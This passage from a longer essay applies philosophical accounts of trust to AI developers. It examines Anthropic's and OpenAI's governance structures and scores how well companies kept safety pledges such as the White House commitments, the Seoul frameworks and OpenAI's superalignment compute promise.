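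| Account | Readers count on it | It promised | Fear of a fine | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Trustworthy | Only if keeping its word is its way of not letting people down | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
| Baier | Trustworthy, if it wishes its readers well | Only if it uses judgement about what the promise is for | Not trustworthy, if fear is its only motive | Not trustworthy |
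| Holton | Trustworthy | Unclear | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
| Hardin | Trustworthy, if it has an interest in serving those readers | Only if breaking its word would cost it something with those readers | Not trustworthy, unless the fine depends on how well it serves readers | Not trustworthy |
| Hawley | Trustworthy, if it would also publish when nobody was waiting | Trustworthy | Trustworthy, if it keeps its other commitments too | Not trustworthy |
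| McGeer and Pettit | Trustworthy, if readers have made their reliance known | Only if readers' open reliance on the promise moves it | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy |

The entries for Holton follow Banu's reading because Holton's own definition concerns the truster, and under it the hospital could trust the developer in any of the four cases. Faulkner has no row because, in his view, a developer's reason for publishing one report can't settle whether the developer is a party to be trusted.

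None of the accounts treats a developer as trustworthy for keeping its commitments by coincidence, not even Hawley's, which has no requirement about motives. A developer that happens to have no broken commitments this year is not thereby *disposed* to avoid them. The accounts differ more over a developer that keeps its commitments for fear of a fine. Hawley can accept that motive in principle, but the condition in the table is demanding. Most of the pledges described so far carry no penalty, so a developer moved only by fines would leave many of them unfulfilled and would fail her test as well. For Hardin, much depends on the design of the law. A fine for failing to post a document gives the developer an interest in posting one, but a fine that rose with the harm readers suffered from omissions would give it an interest in what they needed to know.

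The sharpest disagreement is over the developer that publishes because it promised. Outsiders also have the most reason to care about this case, since a company will probably find it easier to build promise-keeping into its procedures than to keep thousands of employees thinking about hospitals. Real developers will have several of these motives at once. Banu observes that people's actions usually have mixed causes too, which suggests asking which motive would remain if the others disappeared. If lawmakers repealed the fine and the developer kept publishing, then fear of the fine was not its only motive.

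One account doesn't have to fit every case. Simpson thinks that people use the word "trust" for too many different things for any single attitude to be *the* attitude of trust, and Clark thinks that different vulnerabilities call for different kinds of trustworthiness. For safety pledges, the kind needed seems to depend most on how much discretion the developer keeps. When a pledge names five tests and a publication date, the hospital only needs the developer to keep its word, and Jones asks for more than that. But if the pledge lets the developer choose the tests, the developer can't choose well by thinking only about keeping its word, and has to consider what the people waiting for the report are counting on it to find out.

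## Can a company act for the reasons that trust requires?

Jones, Baier and Hawley built their accounts around people, such as plumbers, babysitters and a colleague who has brought too much lunch. These accounts are harder to apply to a company. A developer's chief executive may sign a pledge and leave within a year. Its sales staff may know that a hospital is waiting for a safety report, while the people who set the launch date have never heard of the hospital. Its owners also have claims on the money that a delay would cost. It is therefore unclear whose reasons the hospital is asking about when it asks whether the developer would treat its dependence as a compelling reason.

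If the reasons are the chief executive's, the hospital is trusting her rather than the company, and it has to start again when she leaves. A company's pledge should outlast her tenure. A company's promises seem to survive a change of management, as its debts do, which makes Hawley's account fairly easy to extend to companies. Jones's account also requires something in the company that can notice other people's dependence, give it weight and keep doing so under new leaders.

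### Corporations as friends

In his essay *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier warns against expecting a company to act for the reasons that trust requires. He separates the trust people have in a friend, whose character they know, from their confidence in a taxi driver they have never met, which rests on the laws and technology that make most drivers behave. People use one word for both, and he thinks this leads them to treat corporations as friends when they are services. He expects chatbots to make the mistake more common, since a program that talks like a friend still serves the interests of the company that built it. On his view, a company behaves about as well as the law and its reputation force it to, so people should rely on it only within those limits.

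This is good advice for anyone who has grown fond of a chatbot or a chief executive, and it is a serious problem for Baier's account, because a company can't feel affection. But Jones and Hawley don't require affection. Schneier's view of what motivates companies also generalises from businesses that compete for profit. Universities and charities are often corporations too, and many of them do things that neither the law nor their reputation requires. His argument depends on the pressure that owners and markets put on companies, so it might be weaker for a company that is owned and controlled differently.

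### A committee that disagrees with its members

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, with views and aims that they act on. They rely heavily on a puzzle about voting. In a version for AI developers, a committee of three may release a model if and only if the tests were thorough and the safeguards work.

| | Were the tests thorough? | Do the safeguards work? | Release the model? |
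|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No member is inconsistent, but the committee would be if it adopted all three majority views. It would hold that the model meets both conditions but should not be released, which contradicts its own rule. A committee that has to act and explain itself therefore needs a procedure for such conflicts. If it voted only on the two conditions and let the decision follow, for example, it would release a model that two of its three members would have held back. List and Pettit conclude that a group's view on a question can't always be determined from its members' views on that question alone. They also think such a group can be responsible for what it does if it can understand the moral considerations and control its choice.

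The example also shows that a company can give a reason more weight by changing its decision rule. If any one member's doubt could block a release, the same three people with the same opinions would hold the model back, and the company would be more cautious even though none of them was.

A sceptic can object that a procedure can't care about anyone. Jones's definition partly allows for this, since she counts a person who acts from habit as trustworthy if he would think of the people depending on him when something threatened the habit. A company's equivalent would be a release checklist and someone whose job is to ask who is waiting for the report whenever a manager proposes to skip it.

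Clark reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that organisations consist of the same obligations that make a party trustworthy. When people organise, each invites the others to rely on her to follow a shared decision-making structure. Because they can do this only together, they share the resulting obligation, and Clark holds that this shared obligation constitutes the organisation. Such an organisation can recognise that outsiders rely on it, reason about what it owes them and act on the answer.

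A further difficulty is that a business, on Clark's definition, needs a surplus to survive. Economic reasons will therefore always affect its decisions, and will often outweigh what it owes to people it has invited to rely on it. Clark doesn't think this is philosophically necessary. A business could come to value others' reliance differently, make that attitude hard to reverse, and find investors who accept it and use their influence to support it. But Clark thinks the businesses that manage this are unlikely to be the large and powerful ones, where it would matter most, which in practice is close to Schneier's view.

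### Whether the distinction matters for groups

In *Trustworthy Groups and Organizations* (2017), Hawley asked instead whether the distinction between trust and reliance, which matters so much between people, is worth making for groups. A friend may be hurt to learn that you rely on her only as you rely on a bus timetable. One argument for dropping the distinction for groups is that a developer has no feelings to hurt, and a hospital does it no wrong by treating it as a machine for producing reports.

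But if the hospital dropped the distinction, it would lose its grounds for complaint when a report is missing. The developer offered its pledge as a promise, and it shouldn't escape the complaint by pointing out that it is a group. The distinction also helps with prediction. As soon as a report is bad advertising, a company that publishes reports only because they are good advertising will behave differently from one that publishes them because people need them. So the distinction seems worth keeping for companies, for reasons that have little to do with their feelings.

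### Giving weight to dependence in an organisation

Suppose the developer's new model makes more errors on medical questions than the last one, and the report showing this won't be ready until a week after the planned launch. A conscientious person in the developer's place would remember the hospital, weigh its needs against a week of lost sales, and wait. A company can do the same only if it has made someone responsible for each of those steps.

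Somebody has to know about the hospital and the errors, and whoever sets the date has to learn of both. That requires reporting channels, including one that bypasses a manager who doesn't want to hear, and some protection for the employee who uses it.

The person who sets the launch date must also be free to act on the hospital's needs. If her bonus depends on launching on time, she will consider those needs at every release and set them aside each time, which is the pattern Jones would not excuse. To make the needs a *compelling* reason, the company can give someone else the right to delay a launch. Jones doesn't ask for an overriding reason, so the chief executive might be able to lift the veto in an emergency, but should then have to record why. Otherwise nobody can tell an emergency from ordinary business pressure.

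A safety committee needs money to be competent. Without testers of its own, it can block a release only on suspicion. If its testing budget shrinks in every bad quarter, its veto is weakest when the company is most tempted to launch.

Finally, trustworthiness is a disposition, so the arrangement has to outlast the people who set it up. A rough measure is who could abolish it. If a new chief executive can do so alone, the disposition was her predecessor's rather than the company's. It belongs more plausibly to the company if she needs the consent of people she can't dismiss.

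A veto will last longer if the people who hold it are more independent, but their reasons will then look less like the company's own. A driver whose car won't start until he passes a breath test is reliably sober at the wheel, but nobody would call him responsible for that. We might think better of him if he had fitted the device himself and given up any means of removing it. Clark's view of organisations supports this, because a veto that members have bound themselves to respect is part of how the organisation decides, while a regulator's order comes from outside.

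### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because the legal form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees. The trustees own no shares in the company, as Anthropic (2026) emphasised when the economist Ben Bernanke joined them.

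The trust's main power is over the board. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock market listing, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the trust elects four of the seven directors, one of whom needs further approval. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), says that a committee of the board can refuse the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the question to a vote of employees.

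This makes the trust's majority less secure than it sounds. If the trustees wanted four directors who would stop a dangerous release, they could install three on their own but would need the committee or the staff to accept the fourth. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

For part of 2026, the directors elected by the trust were not a majority of the board. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of these directors had resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by the shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken a tie. The seat was still empty in late October.

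The trustees also cannot simply forbid a release. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he had not seen an explicit mandate even for the board to make such decisions. The trustees can advise and can replace directors, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch that is a week away.

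They are better placed to find out what is going on. Before the listing, according to loops, the company had to warn the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Under version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, it approves the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). Separately, Anthropic widened the channels through which employees can report possible breaches of the policy, and gave them a way to ask informally whether something is a breach.

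These powers suit the present trustees. Besides Bernanke, they are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds will need outside specialists to tell them whether a Risk Report is sound, and the specialists' review can't delay a release unless somebody acts on it.

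The trust's powers also differ in how long they are likely to last. Its right to elect directors comes from a special share, which *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports has no expiry date. Its newer right to outside reviews is weaker, judged by who could abolish it, because it comes from a policy that Anthropic can rewrite. Anthropic put eight versions of that policy into effect between September 2023 and May 2026, including the one that dropped the pause pledge.

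Who chooses the trustees matters just as much. The founders helped select the first ones, and trustees now appoint their successors to one-year terms that they can renew without limit. A body that picks its own members can keep to its purpose for decades, but if it drifts, no one outside can correct it. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", so it still depends on trusting people, in this case the trustees rather than those who run the company.

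### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but the listing did not change the directors' basic duty. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis explained what this duty adds, using Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth, so the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that worry into account. The duty doesn't specify how much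 weight each interest should get, so in Jones's terms it makes the public's dependence a reason but leaves the board to decide whether that reason is compelling.

The public can't enforce even that much. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders just because those outsiders have an interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the competing interests. To sue, they need 2% of the shares in a private company, or either 2% or $2 million worth in a listed one, whichever is less. The listing has therefore made the duty easier to enforce, but only for investors.

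Investors have gained very few votes. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and all the ordinary shares together have the other 49.9%. This goes some way towards Clark's condition that investors accept the company's priorities, since anyone who bought the stock could read beforehand that their votes would generally not affect the outcome. It also gives the founders more power than they would otherwise have. Their special share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. This is unusual, because most safeguards weaken as founders leave. Until the share lapses, the public depends heavily on the founders as well as on the trust.

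Investors and suppliers can pressure a company without voting. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, so it could survive a short pause. A long one would be much harder, because it would still have to pay its bills without revenue from new models. Several suppliers have also become shareholders. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent. Zinner notes that this doesn't show they have used those rights to pressure the company.

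Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund for public purposes, subject to shareholders' approval, and the board may add more as the company's value rises. The fund might, for example, make large donations or help workers whom AI displaces. Safety research stays inside the company because it also has commercial value. So although the fund is evidence of generosity, it doesn't protect the testers' budget in a bad year.

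### OpenAI's foundation and company

OpenAI has a clearer veto. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. As Stokel-Walker reports, a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. It also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

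This is close to what the derivation from Jones calls for. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the ordinary decision to release a model, on the advice of an internal safety group, and a separate committee can stop the release. The committee can also respond to a danger that the company's written thresholds don't cover, as a trustworthy person would. OpenAI can't quietly drop the arrangement, because it agreed the terms with a public official. But it agreed to them to get his consent to its restructuring, so the veto is weaker evidence of the company's own priorities than it would be if OpenAI had volunteered it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement if its structure kept its shares from getting a good price.

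The people who hold the veto are less independent than Anthropic's trustees. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation gets richer as the company does. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

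OpenAI's history is the best reason not to judge a structure by its documents. On 17 November 2023 its board used its undoubted power to dismiss Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that a board may be unable to enforce a decision that staff and investors won't accept, though not that the company overrode a safety decision, since an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety. Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote in one kind of dispute between the trust and the board. That may be wiser than leaving them to revolt, but it makes the trust's power depend partly on what employees value.

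### Is Anthropic untrustworthy unless its governance changes?

Mikhail Samin defends that conclusion in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that Anthropic's leaders have given assurances that their later conduct did not match, and that no independent body is strong enough to hold them to its mission when it matters most. He accepts that the staff have a strong culture of concern about AI risk, but he thinks this gives the leaders a reason to *appear* concerned too, so it is unclear what they would do under pressure.

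A defender of Anthropic can point out that the trust has grown stronger, since it now has the right to fill most of the board's seats and can get outside reviews. loops found nothing in the charter, as amended in September 2026, that let other shareholders override the trust, though the then-unpublished trust agreement could have contained such a mechanism. A defender can also say that culture is a real safeguard, because a developer whose best researchers would resign over a reckless release has a strong reason not to attempt one. Part of Samin's argument still holds, because the trust can't stop a release directly, and outsiders can't easily observe the staff's resolve, which may not last as the company grows.

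A philosophical objection is that Samin conflates two claims. Weak governance might show that trusting Anthropic is unwarranted, because outsiders lack good evidence about it, without showing that Anthropic is untrustworthy. For a person this objection would succeed, since an honest man is still honest when nobody supervises him. It is less convincing for a company, because governance is more than evidence of a company's character. If List and Pettit are right, the rules about who decides, who must listen and who can refuse are a large part of that character. If Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model only because its present leaders have good intentions, the leaders may be trustworthy in that respect, but the company is not yet.

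Samin's title claims too much, because "untrustworthy" still needs a domain. To keep its overseers informed about risks, Anthropic has regular briefings, outside reviews that the trust can request, and a channel for employees to report breaches. Arrangements like these could let a company respond to people's dependence on it, whoever was in charge. His argument is much stronger about holding back a profitable model, because that decision still depends on a few founders, on directors whom the trust can replace only slowly, and on whether the staff would back them.

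## Which kinds of safety pledge have developers kept, and which have they broken?

The domain, the third place in Jones's definition, matters in practice only if a developer's record differs from one domain to another. If the record were much the same everywhere, the hospital could simply ask which company behaves best. Researchers have graded the developers domain by domain, so we can check whether their records differ in this way.

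### The White House commitments, scored

The most detailed check covers the commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the commitments and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored each item separately, with a quotation to support each score. They agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only documents published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

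OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%, against an average of 53%. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Scores differ about as much between commitments as between companies:

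| Commitment | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
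| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic scored 80% overall, but it got full marks on five commitments and zero on the one about problems such as cancer and climate change. Some of these contrasts are less meaningful than they look because each commitment has only two to seven indicators. On a commitment with two, a single document can change a company's score by 50 points.

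A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies could keep every commitment except the one on public reporting without telling anyone. They also have a good reason to say little about how they guard their models, since describing the defences would help a thief. A zero for security therefore doesn't show that a company left its model weights unguarded. (The paper gives the average security score as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it is inconsistent about whether Palantir scored zero or full marks.) Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

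High scores also need careful interpretation. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those received the full score for marking such content because they had none to mark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

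So for most of the commitments, the study shows how much the hospital could learn from a company's documents, which bears more on whether trust would be warranted than on whether the company is trustworthy. Public reporting is the exception, because a company can break that commitment by publishing nothing. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the market rewards. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations, and OpenAI got no credit for reporting its model's limitations. A hospital needs the safety results and limitations far more than the capabilities. A zero for public reporting is not always a broken promise, though, because the study scored each company's flagship model and the commitments cover only models that surpass a stated level.

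### Who published a framework after Seoul

The companies' Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is easier to judge, because a company has either published one or not. The deadline was the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) gives the latest full count. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, and eight of the 20 signatories had not honoured the pledge.

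*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that the 12 signatories that had published a safety framework include all the large American developers. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are borderline. IBM summarised its existing practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If both are generously counted as having kept the pledge, six signatories failed. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026.

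The signatories promised both to publish a framework and to set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model became too risky. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published a framework, but reviewers in 2026 found nothing in it that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI therefore did what people expected if they were counting on it to have a policy, but not if they were counting on it to explain what it would do with a dangerous model.

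xAI is an extreme case of a common weakness. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calculated that a company which adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 51% on the study's criteria. That is almost three times the median score, so a typical company could have made its framework much stronger just by copying its competitors.

The newest pledge is not yet due. Duball reported on 30 September 2026, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.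 Outsiders will soon be able to tell whether the companies met these dates, which is an improvement on the pledges of 2023.

### The grades of summer 2026

In July 2026 a panel of seven outside experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for caution about advanced AI. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, partly from public documents and partly from a survey that five of the companies answered. The reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades. These are the results for five of the nine:

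| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

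Anthropic's grades range from B+ for sharing information to D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. That difference of two full letter grades is larger than the gap between Anthropic's and Meta's overall grades. It would be a serious mistake to trust Anthropic to control a superhuman system because it publishes good documents.

The order of the companies, however, hardly changes. In every row, Anthropic is first or joint first and xAI is last or joint last of these five. The overall grade would therefore be nearly as useful to a hospital choosing between suppliers, but the hospital would need the separate grades to decide how much to depend on the one it chose. The panel's general impressions of a company may have made the order look more stable than it is, but the scores on the White House commitments, which different people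 produced by a different method, show a similar clustering at the top.

The reviewers' most widely reported finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers graded a weakened pledge as a poorer framework, which leaves open whether the company wronged anyone by weakening it.

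The review also found that some companies' conduct fell short of their written policies. Meta's whistleblower-protection policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The reviewers criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba for similar gaps.

There are reasons to discount some of the harsher grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of the panel share its worries. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. The institute concedes that it has to take official reports as truthful, and that it can't assess how well companies protect their weights because they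 rarely disclose this.

Unpublished results are a problem here too. DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. If so, the F fairly reflects what outsiders can know about DeepSeek's testing, though it may underrate the testing itself.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

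Individual pledges show what went wrong in more detail than these scores do. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort over four years. Compute means processing power, and little research on large models is possible without it.

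The domain was the funding of safety research. The public had an interest in the pledge, but researchers relied on it most directly. The announcement invited them to apply, and they could judge from the 20% what resources they would have if they gave up another job to come.

OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%.

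When US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company replied that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence and tied both to superintelligence. Safety work across the company could include work OpenAI would have had to do anyway, such as stopping its chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

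OpenAI might still be able to show that it kept the pledge as worded. The four years run until July 2027, and "secured to date" fixes the amount at a fifth of the compute the company had in mid-2023, which is small now that its capacity has grown many times over. But the researchers needed the compute while they were there, and outsiders can't check either reading of the promise without detailed figures for how OpenAI divides its capacity.

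On Hawley's account, we can't judge OpenAI's conduct until we settle what it had committed to. Jones's account lets us judge sooner. OpenAI knew the team was counting on the compute, because the team kept asking for it. If Fortune's sources were right, the people who allocated the chips did not treat that dependence as a compelling reason to provide them.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

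On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Google labelled the model "experimental", but anyone could use it for free within days. Three weeks after the release, on 16 April, Google published a six-page model card, the usual short document on a model's uses and limits. It published fuller results of the tests for dangerous capabilities near the end of April.

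Google had made two promises relevant to public safety reporting, which is also the domain in the hospital's case. One was the White House commitment on safety reports. The other, made in Seoul, was to assess the risks of its most advanced models, including before deploying them, and to be open about how it did so.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They argued that calling a model experimental did not release Google from its obligations if the public could use it. They were complaining on behalf of people who mostly did not know that Google owed them a report.

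In April, Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had not yet published a model card because the release was experimental, and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August, it said it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It acknowledged to TIME that the institute had received the model only after the release.

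The answers are better on testing than on publication. Nothing suggests that Google skipped its own tests, and the Seoul text does not require a government to test a model before release. The commitments also set no deadline for publishing, and Google's documents appeared before it declared the model ready for general use in June. Google arguably broke no commitment, but a safety report is most useful while people are deciding whether to use the model, and Google let them start without one. If Google thought that experimental releases needed no report, rich trustworthiness required it to make that clear before anyone began to plan around one.

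A similar dispute arose a year later. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 in February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the newsletter asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. In both disputes, Google's defence depended on its own classification of the release.

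### Four lapses that Anthropic reported

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four occasions when it had not met "the full letter" of the requirements. All four concerned testing models for dangerous capabilities. The people relying on those tests included Anthropic's staff, as well as the governments and members of the public to whom the company had presented the policy.

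- *Timing:* The policy required tests every three months, and the latest round finished three days late. Anthropic said that the delay had made the tests better.
- *Tasks:* It replaced the tasks that the policy listed for testing how well a model works on its own, without amending the policy. It thought the new tasks were stronger and the wording ambiguous.
- *Effort:* Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic believed that this was unlikely to have hidden much.
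- *Margin:* In one domain, it had not designed the tests to give the early warning that the policy required, a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. It said that its current techniques could not make such predictions with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than a minimal risk to its models' safety. That seems right for the three days. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that doesn't draw out what a model can do may pass a dangerous model, and Anthropic had only its own estimate of how much it had missed.

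For three of the four lapses, the developer's remedy included a change to the policy. It extended the three months to six, clarified the ambiguity about tasks, and added a note about the problem with the margin. For the missing techniques, it described only a change in practice, which was to track such gaps systematically. Some of these revisions were sensible, since a rule that forces rushed tests is a bad rule. But if a developer always responds to a lapse by relaxing the requirement, its compliance record will be excellent but give less reason for trust each year.

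The disclosure itself counts in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders could hardly have discovered that a round of internal tests had finished three days late. A company that reports small failures nobody would have noticed gives people some reason to believe it when it reports none. That reason is modest, because admitting minor faults does a company little harm, and it could admit them while concealing a major one.

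### Could not or would not

A developer can fail to keep a promise because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't give the promise enough weight. Jones's definition has a separate clause for each cause, and the two causes call for different responses. The hospital can help a willing but inexpert developer by telling it which errors matter in medicine. Telling an expert but unwilling developer the same thing won't help, because it already knows.

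Anthropic's missing safety margin looks like a failure of competence, since the company said its techniques were not good enough. Not trying some methods of drawing out a model's abilities was probably one too, because the methods were well known and needed few resources, and the company gained little by leaving them out. Anthropic chose to delay by three days, but this gave the testers more time, and commercial pressure usually leads companies to give them less.

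Google's delay is harder to explain as incompetence. Google had the staff and the results, and it produced a model card within about three weeks. The most likely explanation is that it did not think the report was worth delaying a launch for. OpenAI's compute pledge is also hard to explain as incompetence, because the company had secured the chips before it made the promise and only had to decide who got them. In both cases, though, outsiders are inferring a motive from conduct, and an honest disagreement about what the pledge covered could have led to the same conduct.

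Over time it becomes harder to tell whether a company is unable or unwilling to keep a pledge, because it can buy the competence it lacks. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine developers ran trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people do harm. Such trials compare how far one group of volunteers gets on a task with the model and how far another gets without it. They are slow and expensive, but these are some of the richest companies in the world. A firm that can't run a proper test this year may lack the expertise, but if it still can't several years later, it has probably decided not to acquire it.

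### How finely to divide a record

All this supports judging developers by domain, but it doesn't settle how large a domain should be. Jones requires a domain to be broader than a single act. A hospital will miss a pattern in a developer's record if its domains are too broad, and will have no record to judge by if they are too narrow.

A small calculation shows both dangers. Suppose the developer has owed ten safety reports and published eight, and that the two missing ones were for the only models that had tested badly. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record. It adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials:

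- *One domain, all reports:* (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%.
- *Reports with good results:* (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 90%.
- *Reports with bad results:* (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 25%.

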